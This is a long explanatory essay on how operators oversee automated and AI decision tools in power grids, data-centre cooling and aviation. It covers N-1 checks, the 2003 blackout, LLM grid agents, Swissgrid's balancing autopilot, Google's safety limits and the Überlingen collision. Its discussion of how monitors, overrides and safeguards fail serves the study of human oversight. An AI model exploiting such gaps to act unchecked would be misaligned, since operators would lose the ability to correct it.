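Four operators completed every task without help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task. The trust score reflects a group that had little experience with AI tools and was neutral about relying on them but positive about their potential.

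Only three operators rated usability and workload. The researchers chose two because they had done especially well on the tasks, and a third with weaker results to see whether familiarity made a difference. A workload rating of zero from three people in an unhurried test is weak evidence of what the workload would be on a night with several alarms.

The task score records whether operators could find their way through the dashboard, not how good their decisions were. The study included no case in which the tool offered a poor plan, as its researchers acknowledge, so it doesn't show whether operators would have noticed one. A trust score of 69.2 could be too high or too low, depending on how often the tool is wrong. Experiments on automation bias examine whether people notice poor recommendations.

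In the recordings, all three operators looked at the default plan and located the congestion before asking for alternatives, so they had formed a view of the problem before seeing a solution. Near the beginning, each chose which day and which version of the data to load. Everything on the later screens depends on that choice, so a mistake there would produce plans that look reasonable but are for the wrong situation. At the end, operators sometimes skipped the drawings that show the exact switching actions because they already knew the actions. This is efficient when the shortlist is fixed, but it becomes risky when the list changes, because a familiar-looking plan may now involve a different switch.

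Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, found that GridOptions still gives one-way assistance, informing operators without letting them steer its search. They propose letting operators fix one substation's layout, for instance, and ask for a new optimisation around it, which would let them test their own doubts. This is still a design, and they have not reported a trial with operators.

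### The N-1 test on three lines

Grid companies call the test for the loss of any single element "N-1", because a grid of N elements must keep working with one missing. The simulator loads the starting state (the position of every switch, the power each generator feeds in and the power each customer draws) and makes the proposed change. It then runs a load flow calculation with everything in service, and repeats it with each element removed in turn.

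Take three equal lines, each rated at 100 megawatts (MW), that together feed a town drawing 210 MW. Each carries 70 MW, and with everything in service the operator sees no problem. If one line trips, half of its load shifts to each of the other two:

70 + (0.5 × 70) = 105 MW

Both are now over their limit, so the grid fails the N-1 test. Suppose a switching action would move 20 MW to another route. The three lines would then carry 190 MW in total, and after the loss of one, each of the other two would carry 190 ÷ 2 = 95 MW, so the action passes the test.

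The 210 MW was a forecast. If demand turns out 8 per cent higher and the action still moves 20 MW, the calculation becomes

(210 × 1.08 − 20) ÷ 2 = 103.4 MW,

and the approved action fails. It stops passing once demand is about 4.8 per cent above the forecast. An operator who sees 95 per cent can judge that the margin is thin, whereas a green tick would hide it. GridOptions shows the loadings, which makes it better than a bare pass or fail.

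The operator would have trouble noticing later that the margin had failed. With all three lines in service, the higher demand raises the flow on each from 63.3 to 68.9 MW, which is still far below 100 MW. Only a new N-1 test with current measurements would show that the next outage would cause an overload. If the outage comes before that test, she has only as long to intervene as the two remaining lines can withstand the overload.

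### What a passed check leaves open

Forecast errors like the one in the example are common. Viebahn and colleagues write that day-ahead and intraday data are "usually flawed", and suggest evaluating plans afterwards against real-time data with a different load-flow program. Koster and colleagues note that forecasts improve closer to real time, but operators then have less time to act on them. In their proposed design, the tool would repeat its studies as forecasts change and alert the operator when a plan's limits no longer hold.

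Plans can also change after they have been checked. The German grid company E.ON Netz and its neighbours had prepared to disconnect a 380-kilovolt line between 1 and 5 a.m. on 5 November 2006, but E.ON Netz moved the work to the previous evening. The *Interim Report* (2006) by ENTSO-E's predecessor found that the company told its neighbours very late and that the new time had not been properly prepared and checked. Its dispatchers judged from experience, without an N-1 calculation, that the grid would be secure, but later analysis showed that it was not. About half an hour after the disconnection, another line was close to its limit, and the dispatchers joined two busbars, expecting to reduce its current by 80 amperes. They did not simulate this either, and the current rose.

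This is a good argument for simulating even simple actions, but a simulation could have repeated one of the errors made in 2006. E.ON Netz had not taken into account that the protective equipment at the two ends of the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line had different settings. A program that used only the higher setting would have approved a flow that could trip the line at the other end.

Simplified physics can mislead in another way. Power lines also carry reactive power, which does no useful work but uses up capacity. DC load flow leaves it out. If a line carries 95 MW and 35 megavars of reactive power, its total load is

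√(95² + 35²) ≈ 101 megavolt-amperes,

which is more than a limit of 100. GridOptions' AC calculation can catch this before the plan reaches an operator. It can't rescue a good layout that the DC screening wrongly threw out, because that layout never gets an AC test.

A load flow describes the grid after it has settled, so it doesn't show whether voltages and generators will swing dangerously before then. Viebahn and colleagues list these dynamic effects as possible additions to the search, along with voltage and phase-angle differences. Those differences can determine whether an operator can safely use a coupler. The standard N-1 test also doesn't cover two simultaneous failures. A plan that passes every calculation may still be impractical, because some switches can't be operated from the control room. The dashboard marks those switches, and a later version may exclude them.

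The search in GridOptions approximates the physics, and the simulator that checks its results can correct the approximation. But both use the same grid model and forecast, and a search for the lowest loading tends to favour layouts that look better than they are because of errors in that data. If a technician has entered a line limit of 120 MW instead of 100, the search will favour a plan that relies on the extra 20 MW, and the plan will pass the simulation. An independent check would need some data from another source, such as live measurements or a neighbouring company's model.

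### The checker that nobody had switched back on

On 14 August 2003 a blackout spread across the north-eastern United States and part of Canada. It began in Ohio, where FirstEnergy ran the grid. The Midwest ISO (MISO), the regional reliability coordinator, was supposed to watch the wider area and warn companies when one more failure would cause trouble, but it couldn't do so for most of that afternoon.

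MISO relied on a *state estimator*, a program that combines incomplete measurements with a grid model to calculate the condition of the whole network. MISO's contingency analysis, an N-1 test on the live grid, started from the estimator's result. At about 12:15 the estimator produced a result with too large an error, because the model still showed a disconnected line in Indiana as in service. An analyst corrected the line's status and had good results from both programs by 13:07. To work on the problem, he had turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to turn it back on before he went to lunch.

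Staff discovered this at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again. Another line, Stuart–Atlanta, had tripped at 14:02, and the model did not receive its status automatically. At 15:09 an engineer asked about the line, and a MISO operator wrongly replied that it was in service. The engineer kept trying with the wrong status for another 20 minutes, until a call to the neighbouring coordinator established that the line was out. The contingency analysis worked at 15:41, and both tools were running automatically again by 16:04, two minutes before the uncontrollable cascade began.

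In the meantime, FirstEnergy's alarm software had stopped shortly after 14:14, and for over an hour nobody in the control room realised it. A large generating unit had already shut down at 13:31. After a 345-kilovolt line touched a tree and tripped at 15:05, the grid was no longer guaranteed to survive one more failure. FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analyses, and it ran none after either event. Its operators discounted calls from other companies about the growing problems because their own outdated screens looked normal. By about 15:46 the only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late.

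The broken estimator did not cause the trees to touch the lines. A working one would have given MISO a reason to warn FirstEnergy, though FirstEnergy might not have acted on the warning. The failure was comparatively visible because the estimator compares its model with measured flows, and it could not produce a reliable result when the two disagreed. A day-ahead check has no measurements of tomorrow's flows to compare with its model, so it will usually produce a complete and tidy table even when a line status is wrong. An operator therefore needs to see when the check last ran and which data it used, as well as its result.

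### Language models that hand the arithmetic to a solver

Recent research puts a language model between the engineer and the simulator. The engineer types a request in ordinary words, and the model breaks it into steps, calls a conventional load-flow solver and summarises the output. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, found this arrangement in much of the work on power grids. Language models can produce convincing numbers without calculating anything, so researchers leave the calculations to the solver.

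*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, presents one such system, GridDebugAgent, for diagnosing and repairing problems in simulated grids. Its test set has 13 scenarios for each grid, of which twelve have problems such as line outages, overloads or voltages outside their limits, and one is normal. The agent tries an action, runs a load flow and uses the result to choose the next action. In one case it disconnected a line to simulate an outage, found excessive voltage at two points, lowered the generators' settings and ran the load flow again, which showed no remaining violations.

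*Grid-Agent* (2025) adds more safeguards. The system first checks whether the proposed command is valid and whether the load-flow calculation can still find a solution. It then makes the change in a sandbox, a copy of the grid model with no connection to real equipment. A separate validator looks for remaining violations and new ones elsewhere. If the plan hasn't improved the grid, the system automatically rolls the copy back to its earlier state. These steps help reject bad plans before anyone acts on them, but a rollback in the sandbox doesn't prove that an operator could undo the action on the real grid.

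A reliable solver also can't help if the language model runs the wrong calculation. In the three-line example, a plain load flow before the switching action finds 70 MW on each line and no violations. If the operator asked whether the grid was secure and the model ran only that calculation, it could report "no violations" with accurate numbers. The N-1 test would have found 105 MW. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a system for studying new grid connections, leaves quantitative decisions to solvers and checks its answers against their output. In a test with 50 scenarios, it still selected the right tool only 84.0 per cent of the time.

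Such mistakes are easier to find if the system records each request. *Grid-Orch* (2026) ties every step of an analysis to a specific solver call with defined inputs and outputs, so an engineer can see that the system ran a plain load flow instead of an N-1 test. But she will see this only if she checks the calls, and the fluent summary above them gives her little reason to check.

The French transmission company RTE is trying this on its own software. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes language-model agents connected to the simulator that RTE uses internally. In preliminary tests, including some on real-size grids, an agent completed a multi-step N-1 study, but Picault and Goubet have not yet published success rates. They want experts to validate plans and critical actions, and they want each user's role to determine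 which tools the agent can use. An N-1 study can produce more results than a language model can take in at once, so RTE's software filters them first and keeps the full results available on request. The filter is therefore part of the check, because the agent may never mention a near-violation that the filter removed.

Al-Refai and colleagues conclude that these systems often check whether a particular output is feasible but do not prove that the agent can't take an unsafe step. Most tests also use curated cases, with few corrupted measurements or outdated grid layouts. In tests of GAIA, an advisory system for dispatchers, correct recommendations could arrive late or without enough urgency during rare events. Such advice would pass a simulation even if the operator no longer had time to use it.

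### Who answers for the model behind the check

GridOptions is designed so that the operator makes every decision, and she would have to explain her choice of plan. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) argue that responsibility should stay with operators when they work with an AI assistant. They also warn that operators who rely too much on persuasive recommendations may lose the expertise they need when the system fails. GridOptions takes over the search that grid operators have mostly done by hand, so the operator gets less practice at the skill she would need to doubt a plan.

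It seems fair to hold the operator to account for ignoring a red cell in the table or loading the wrong day. It seems much less fair if the table was green because somebody had entered a wrong line limit months earlier, since she can't inspect thousands of model entries in an evening. TenneT chooses the simulator, the forecasts and the list of outages to test, so it should answer for them. It can do so credibly only if a named person or team is in charge of each. A software supplier may have to answer to TenneT for a fault in its program, but it can't know when TenneT's data shows the wrong position for a breaker in the field.

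The official US-Canadian task force on the 2003 blackout named operator error among the causes, together with line maintenance and a lack of reactive power. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) reports that the task force also recommended that a single body develop and enforce reliability rules. This recommendation matters because the operators' mistakes had earlier causes that a better-trained operator on the afternoon shift could not have fixed. FirstEnergy had no routine for contingency analysis and no alarm for the failure of its alarm system, and MISO's model lacked automatic updates for lines that it depended on.

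Investigators can tell such failures apart only if the records cover the check as well as the decision. Al-Refai and colleagues want records of who requested an action, what data the system used, which constraints it checked and who approved the result. They found that papers on grid agents rarely specify who is responsible, how approvals work or how the system logs an operator's override. For a plan from GridOptions, the record would also need to show which versions of the grid model, forecast and shortlist were used, and when the last simulation ran. An engineer could then rerun the check with the forecast and with the measured demand to see whether the operator ignored a warning or never received one.

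## Swissgrid and Google: from advice to automatic control with an override

TenneT's operators can spend an evening choosing a plan, but operators at Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, have only minutes to balance supply and demand. The Swissgrid operators hardly used their advisory tool. Swissgrid then let the tool act automatically under supervision, as Google had done seven years earlier with the cooling of its data centres. Both companies made the change partly because following the advice took operators too much time and effort.

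### A recommendation tool that became an autopilot

Electricity generation has to match consumption at every moment to hold the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. When solar output falls short of the forecast, for example, Swissgrid buys balancing energy by paying some power stations to produce more than they had planned. Part of this reserve responds automatically to a control signal, and the rest has to be ordered. According to Swissgrid's project page, *Optimizer Autopilot*, the company uses the ordered reserve first and saves the automatic reserve for critical situations.

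The ordered reserve is slow. Swissgrid (2022) gives its activation time as 12.5 minutes on a European trading platform. Switzerland can't join the platform for political reasons, but Swissgrid has adapted its own market to match. An operator therefore has to order the reserve based on a forecast. Suppose that at 2 p.m. she expects a shortfall of 200 MW at 2:15. If she orders at once, the power arrives in time, but if the shortfall never comes, Swissgrid has bought 200 MW that it must then offset. If she waits until 2:10 to be surer, the power arrives at 2:22:30, and the automatic reserve has to cover the gap for seven and a half minutes.

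The Optimizer grew out of several master's theses on this decision. Steiner, a communication manager at Swissgrid, tells its history from the company's side in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*. Operators were sceptical of the prototype because they had been activating balancing energy for decades. They hardly used it, partly because it took a lot of time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help, and use went up. The teams involved then decided at a joint meeting to simply try automation, and between January and May 2025 they turned the tool into an autopilot.

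The project manager, Giulio Ferraris, recalls a common goal of making the tool's usage rate as high as possible. Usage rate is a poor measure of whether a tool is ready to act alone. Operators may ignore a recommendation because they know better or because they have no time to read it, and extra staff would fix only the lack of time. A better test would have been to compare the recommendations operators ignored with what they did instead, and work out which was cheaper and safer. Swissgrid may have done this, but it has not published the results.

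Steiner also doesn't mention an approval stage between advice and automation. Such a stage would have saved most of the labour and produced a record of refusals, but operators who were too busy to use the tool might well have approved recommendations without reading them.

### What Swissgrid's operators can check

Swissgrid's *Applied AI and data* describes how the autopilot uses machine learning to forecast how much balancing energy the grid will need. It then selects the cheapest offers and activates them. According to Steiner, operators regularly check and categorise the results to keep an overview.

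An operator can check the results of an order only after it is placed. In the 200 MW example, the operator could see at 2:15 that the shortfall had not appeared and record the order as poor. Such records would help engineers find a pattern of errors, but they would not prevent the first error. Swissgrid's public descriptions leave out how operators stop an order, how often they do so, and whether they see the forecast before the autopilot acts on it.

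An operator who can see the forecast might still struggle to judge it. Swissgrid automated partly because the decision is too complex for people to analyse in real time. But Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the person monitoring it has no adequate way to tell which decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" and thought the monitor could judge only whether the decisions looked acceptable overall. A Swissgrid operator could probably spot a large order in the wrong direction, but not a slightly wrong choice among dozens of offers.

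Many such errors would only cost money, but the more serious ones would use up reserves. According to Swissgrid's *Swiss control power markets*, the company deploys three types of reserve one after another when a major power station fails, so that some remains for another unexpected event. An autopilot that repeatedly underestimated shortfalls would leave the automatic reserve to cover them, so the grid would have less protection against the next failure even though its frequency still looked normal.

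No independent evaluation of the autopilot appears to be public. Swissgrid seems to have its own figures. Its job advertisement *ML & Optimization Engineer* (2026) asks for someone to track the "real-world gains and losses" of one module and promises features with a "million-euro impact". Outsiders can't easily work out the autopilot's effect from the total cost of balancing, because Swissgrid (2026) introduced a new pricing mechanism on 1 January 2026 to reduce the need for balancing energy. By then, the autopilot had run for about seven months under the old prices.

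### Google's cooling system, 2016 to 2018

Google's case is now historical, and it posed less risk to human life than air traffic control or running a power grid. If the cooling fails, servers overheat and have to shut down, which is expensive but seldom dangerous. The case is still useful here because Google described its safeguards in more detail than Swissgrid has.

In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced a system that recommended settings for fans, pumps and other cooling equipment. Data-centre staff decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this saved around 40 per cent of the energy used for cooling. But the staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get the same savings without the manual work. *Safety-first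 AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that the system now controlled the equipment directly at several data centres.

Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software discards low-confidence actions and checks its choice against safety limits that the data centre's operators have written. It sends the chosen settings to the site, where the local control system checks them against its own limits before applying them.

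Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the site then returns to its previous rules. The system also monitors itself for breaches of the limits. If it finds one, it automatically switches to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid jolting the equipment. The last of the eight safeguards is constant communication between the cloud software and the plant.

The double check is a good defence against a software fault in the cloud, because the local system can reject an absurd instruction. But like TenneT's simulation, it can't catch an error in data that both checks rely on, such as a reading from a faulty thermometer.

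The freedom to leave AI control helps only if operators can tell when to use it. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, said he was amazed when the system took advantage of winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which saved energy. He was right to let it continue, but a dangerous mistake could have surprised him in the same way. An operator could question an odd setting before trying it when the system only advised, but under automatic control she notices it after it has taken effect. This is acceptable for cooling because there are written limits and the process changes fairly slowly, but other applications may lack one or both of these safeguards.

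When direct control began, energy use per unit of cooling was 12 per cent lower than before the AI system, and nine months later it was about 30 per cent lower. A site that originally needed 0.60 kilowatts (kW) of power for each ton of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed) would have needed 0.53 kW at the start of direct control and 0.42 kW nine months later. Because the comparison is with past performance, new equipment or other changes at the sites could account for part of the gain.

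The result was also lower than the 40 per cent from the advisory years, although Google may not have measured the two in the same way. Gamble and Gao explain that they had deliberately confined the system to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later. It is hard to say how Google runs its cooling today. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still describes the system as working, but it repeats the 2016 savings, so it is weak evidence of the current arrangement.

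### Trials in two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a more careful test of a later version of the system, carried out with the building-management company Trane Technologies at two sites. One was a university's cooling plant, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, software uses the results of its actions to learn which ones to choose.

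At each site, the AI system and the existing rule-based controller alternated daily for three months. The researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and similar demand for cooling. They left out the two hours after each switch, when the previous controller still affected the plant. The AI system used about 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less in the mixed building. These reductions are smaller than Google's 30 per cent but more convincing, because the rule-based controller ran in the same season and engineers had tuned it beforehand.

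The researchers had to turn the building managers' knowledge into 59 limits on the system's actions and 24 on conditions such as temperatures and flow rates. The action limits are easy to enforce because the software simply never proposes a forbidden setting. For the conditions, it has to predict what each setting would lead to. It does this with several neural networks, trained slightly differently, and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. It keeps an action only if

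average prediction + α × spread of the predictions ≤ limit,

where α determines how cautious the system is. Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 7.0 °C and α is 1. An action with an average prediction of 6.7 °C and a spread of 0.2 °C passes, at 6.9 °C. One with an average of 6.6 °C and a spread of 0.5 °C fails, at 7.1 °C, although its average is lower. The software starts with up to 100,000 candidate actions, removes those that fail, and usually picks the one with the best predicted energy use after a penalty for uncertainty.

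Now and then the system instead favours an action because the networks disagree about it, in order to learn from the result. An operator therefore can't easily tell whether an unfamiliar setting is a discovery, an experiment or a mistake. The system also retrains every day, so what she learned about it last month may no longer hold.

An early version of the model predicted energy use accurately, but its predictions did not depend on the equipment settings, so it was useless for choosing them. The rule-based controller had used nearly the same settings throughout the historical data, so the networks could predict well from the weather and the load alone. The researchers found the fault by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing its response with what cooling engineers expected. Ordinary monitoring would have missed it, since a person who saw only accurate forecasts would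 have had good reason to trust the model.

The AI system broke the limits on conditions about as often as the old controller did, and some limits were too tight for either to meet. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that control went back to the old rules when no permitted action was safe. The survey treats the trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It also doubts whether public sources establish that Google's data-centre system used reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to it.

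### From judging actions to setting limits

At both companies, operators used to judge each action and carry it out themselves. Now they watch the system act and step in if something looks wrong. Google's system makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. Spending two minutes on each would take an operator 9.6 hours, so reviewing every decision in detail is not feasible.

The result of doing nothing has also changed. When Google's staff ignored a recommendation, the plant kept its existing settings. Under automatic control, new settings take effect unless someone leaves AI mode. At Swissgrid, if an operator did nothing about a shortfall, it used to be left to the automatic reserve, but now the autopilot places an order. When the operator is busy, this change is an improvement if the forecast is right and makes things worse if it is wrong.

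Setting limits has become a much larger part of the work. An operator can refuse advice for a reason nobody has written down, but an automatic system needs such reasons stated exactly in advance. Luo and colleagues found that building managers could easily recognise a problem when they saw one, but struggled to list every possible problem beforehand. Some of the limits they did list conflicted with one another, which left the software with no permitted action. The researchers then worked with Trane to decide which limits were really necessary. Relaxing a limit is also a decision about how much risk to accept, even though it can look like routine debugging.

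Responsibility for an error shifts toward the people who write the system's limits. Suppose the system damages a chiller because nobody wrote a limit on how quickly a valve may close. The operator on duty did not choose the action and may have had no warning. In the two buildings, the managers, Trane and the researchers drew up the limits together, so each could have blamed the others. Google's operators wrote some of their own limits. This lets people who know the plant make the decision, but it also makes them answerable for situations they failed to imagine.

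Swissgrid built its autopilot in-house, so it can't blame a supplier for the design. In its advertisement, Swissgrid makes the engineer "responsible for the performance of your algorithm", including the money the module gains or loses, and requires secure and reliable code. Neither the advertisement nor Steiner's article identifies who sets the limits on what the autopilot may order, or who must approve changes to them.

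### Handing control back

When a Google site leaves AI control, it returns to an older automatic system that ran it adequately for years, so nobody has to adjust pumps by hand. The operator needs to recognise the problem and make the switch, and can then take her time finding the cause. Many processes have no such fallback, so the operator has to control them manually when the AI is switched off.

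In oil and gas drilling, the crew must keep the pressure in the well high enough to hold back oil and gas but low enough not to crack the rock, and they can't measure everything that happens underground. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, reports on research into automated drilling at the institute NORCE. Rodica Mihai and her colleagues there recommend a method called Safe Mode Management for when the automatic system can't continue. The system first moves the operation into a temporary safe state instead of shutting down abruptly or leaving everything to the operator at once. For instance, the drill bit might stop advancing while the pumps keep running. The driller then has time to work out what is wrong before taking control.

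The NORCE researchers illustrate this need with three invented scenarios. In one, a drilling system acts on uncertain data, and the driller can't see enough of its reasoning to intervene in time. In another, a system controls well pressure under an operator's supervision but doesn't clearly show the basis for its decisions. In the third, a language model produces a drilling plan with errors, and its users don't understand the model's limitations. A safe state would help in the first two scenarios, provided that the system detects a problem, but it would do little about a faulty plan that everyone believes is sound.

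Bainbridge explained why people need the extra time. Operators who control a process by hand have a mental picture of its condition, including what they expect to happen next and what they plan to do. Some used to arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. Someone who has only been watching an automatic system doesn't have this picture, so if she has to act quickly, she acts on very little information.

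The operator is also out of practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner. When the process swings, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her correction. She also needs more skill than usual, because she takes over when something has already gone wrong.

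Operators can't be relied on to watch an automatic system continuously. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but someone has to notice when an alarm fails, and at FirstEnergy in 2003 nobody did for over an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

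Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Luo and colleagues give an example, though they don't present it as a problem. Their system became more robust by learning to correct for miscalibrated temperature sensors. But if the cooling runs well despite a bad sensor, maintenance staff have less reason to look for the fault, and the old controller gets the same bad readings when it takes over. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to report unusual changes even while keeping the process within its limits.

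The more reliable an autopilot is, the less practice its operator gets at manual control. An operator who works 200 eight-hour shifts a year is on duty for 1,600 hours. If the autopilot is unavailable for one hour in every thousand, she controls the process by hand for 1.6 hours a year. If engineers improve that to one hour in ten thousand, she gets less than ten minutes. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training where that is impractical. Fifteen minutes a shift would give this operator 50 hours of practice a year. It would also reduce efficiency somewhat, which an operating company that introduced the autopilot to save money may be reluctant to accept.

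Swissgrid's operators still have the advantage of having done the job themselves. In the plants Bainbridge studied, the people monitoring automatic systems were also mostly former manual operators, and she worried that their successors would lack that experience. Swissgrid has not described how it will train people who join after May 2025 to order balancing energy without the autopilot.

### When many companies automate

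So far, each operator has supervised one system. But power companies also affect one another, so a tool that works well at one may cause trouble once many use it. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect in a simulation, described in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND.

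The players in the simulation are companies. Some generate electricity, and others, called load aggregators, decide how much demand to serve. Each tries to increase its own payoff, and all of them lose if supply and demand don't match. In every round the program picks one company at random, which may change its output or demand. Better actions are more likely, but a company occasionally picks a bad one. The probability of an action a with payoff u(a) is

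exp(T × u(a)) ÷ the sum of exp(T × u) over all available actions,

and a higher T makes bad choices rarer. Companies with AI can choose from every possible action, while those without it can choose only actions close to their current one.

The researchers ran each version 50 times for 1,000 rounds. With one AI company of each type, the system improved slowly towards its best result. With a few more of each, it improved faster and stayed fairly stable, although the paper is inconsistent about whether this happened with three or six of each. As the number rose further, more runs moved away from the best result and settled in a much worse state. In this model, an AI company could make one drastic change that the others could not offset. The companies without AI could make only small mistakes, and they steadied the system.

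Suppose a company has three actions, with payoffs of 0, −1 and −5, and T is 1. It will pick the worst action about five times in 1,000 choices. If a company without AI can't reach that action, it will never pick it.

The example also shows a weakness in the model. If T is 2, the company picks the worst action only about 4 times in 100,000 choices. A real AI tool would presumably help a company choose better as well as give it more options. Tapia and colleagues also tested better choice, faster decisions and more reliable communications, but only one at a time, and none caused the same decline. Their main result therefore concerns companies that can make much larger changes without getting better at avoiding bad ones.

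The paper also has not gone through peer review, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they adapted. The simulation cannot represent overloaded lines or cascading failures, so it can't predict blackouts. In a popular summary, RAND describes the work as simulations of "a working power grid", which makes it sound more realistic than it is.

When the researchers restricted AI companies to small changes, the system became stable, but at a lower level than in the best runs with only a few unrestricted AI companies. This result is relevant to Swissgrid's choices and also to Google's, since Google made a similar trade when it narrowed its system's range and accepted smaller savings. Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, or limiting AI tools to positions where their mistakes can't do disproportionate damage.

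Oversight inside each company may not be enough if the problem arises from how companies' actions interact. An operator could judge her own company's action reasonable without seeing that ten other companies were about to respond to it. In its summary, RAND also proposes test environments where companies can try AI applications before connecting them to the grid. Testing one company's tool would not reveal effects that appear only once many companies use it, so someone would have to test the tools together.

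## The Überlingen collision: advice that outranks the controller

Google's data-centre operators can leave AI control when they disagree with it. Airline pilots have much less freedom with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which instructs them to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. International rules now require them to comply even if a controller orders the opposite. TCAS is rule-based automation and does not learn from data, but it is the best documented case of binding machine advice. The Überlingen collision killed 71 people in July 2002, when the rules did not yet make clear whether TCAS or the controller took priority.

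### Coordinated climbs and descents

TCAS works without any equipment on the ground. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically with their altitude. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and successive replies show how fast the distance is shrinking. From these the computer estimates, every second,

time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed.

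At cruising height, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach. This only warns the pilots, who should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. At about 35 seconds it issues a *resolution advisory* (RA), such as "climb, climb". The pilot should begin to respond within five seconds and reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

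Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, and one climbs while the other descends, each at that rate for 24 seconds. Each moves 600 feet, so they pass 1,200 feet apart. If one crew obeys its RA and the other flies level, they pass 600 feet apart. If the second crew moves in the same direction at the same rate, they gain no separation. An RA is therefore good advice to one crew only if the other crew doesn't do the opposite of its own RA.

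### Fifty seconds over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots on board was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels. A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, many of them schoolchildren. Both were at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, in airspace controlled from Zurich. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

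| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller begins ordering the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | His order ends and the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down; TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing |
| 21:34:58 | 34 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
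| 21:34:59 | 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the "climb" advisory; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his order |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS issues "increase descent" in the Boeing |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev, and the copilot calls it out |
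| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Either the controller's order or TCAS would probably have prevented the collision alone. Each aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet, so if either had stayed level, they would have passed roughly that far apart. The BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not acted. It also assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

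The version of TCAS on board could have reversed the Boeing's RA to a climb, but only if several conditions were met. One was that the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. They were less than 100 feet apart in height and descending at almost the same rate, so TCAS did not reverse the RA. When the Boeing's captain obeyed "increase descent", the gap in height shrank.

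Both crews had seen the other aircraft, but on a moonless night they couldn't judge its height or path from its lights well enough to choose a manoeuvre. The controller also made it harder for the Tupolev's crew to find the other aircraft by telling them it was ahead to the right, when it was ahead to the left.

### One controller at two desks

*Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) reconstructs the timeline from the viewpoints of both crews and the controller. The controller's timeline shows how little information about the conflict reached him.

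Two controllers were on duty for all of Zurich's airspace that night. At about 21:15 one went to rest in a lounge, out of calling distance, and would not normally have returned until morning. No official procedure allowed this, but managers at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, had knowingly tolerated it for years. The other controller, Peter Nielsen, stayed with one assistant, who had no authority to control aircraft.

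Meanwhile, technicians were changing how the centre divided its airspace. Their work put the radar system into a fallback mode without the visual conflict alert, which would have warned Nielsen about two and a half minutes before the collision. He didn't know it was missing. The technicians also wanted to switch off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. Nielsen refused at first because he needed them, then agreed a few minutes later when a departing system manager asked again.

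Then a delayed Airbus needed to land at Friedrichshafen. Nielsen handled it from the next desk, on a different radio frequency and with a radar picture at a different scale. He tried repeatedly to telephone the airport, but the backup telephone system had a fault. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict at 21:33:24 and tried eleven times to call Zurich, but could not get through. Three qualified colleagues were in the room for the technical work, but nobody had explained their roles to Nielsen, so he did not ask them for help.

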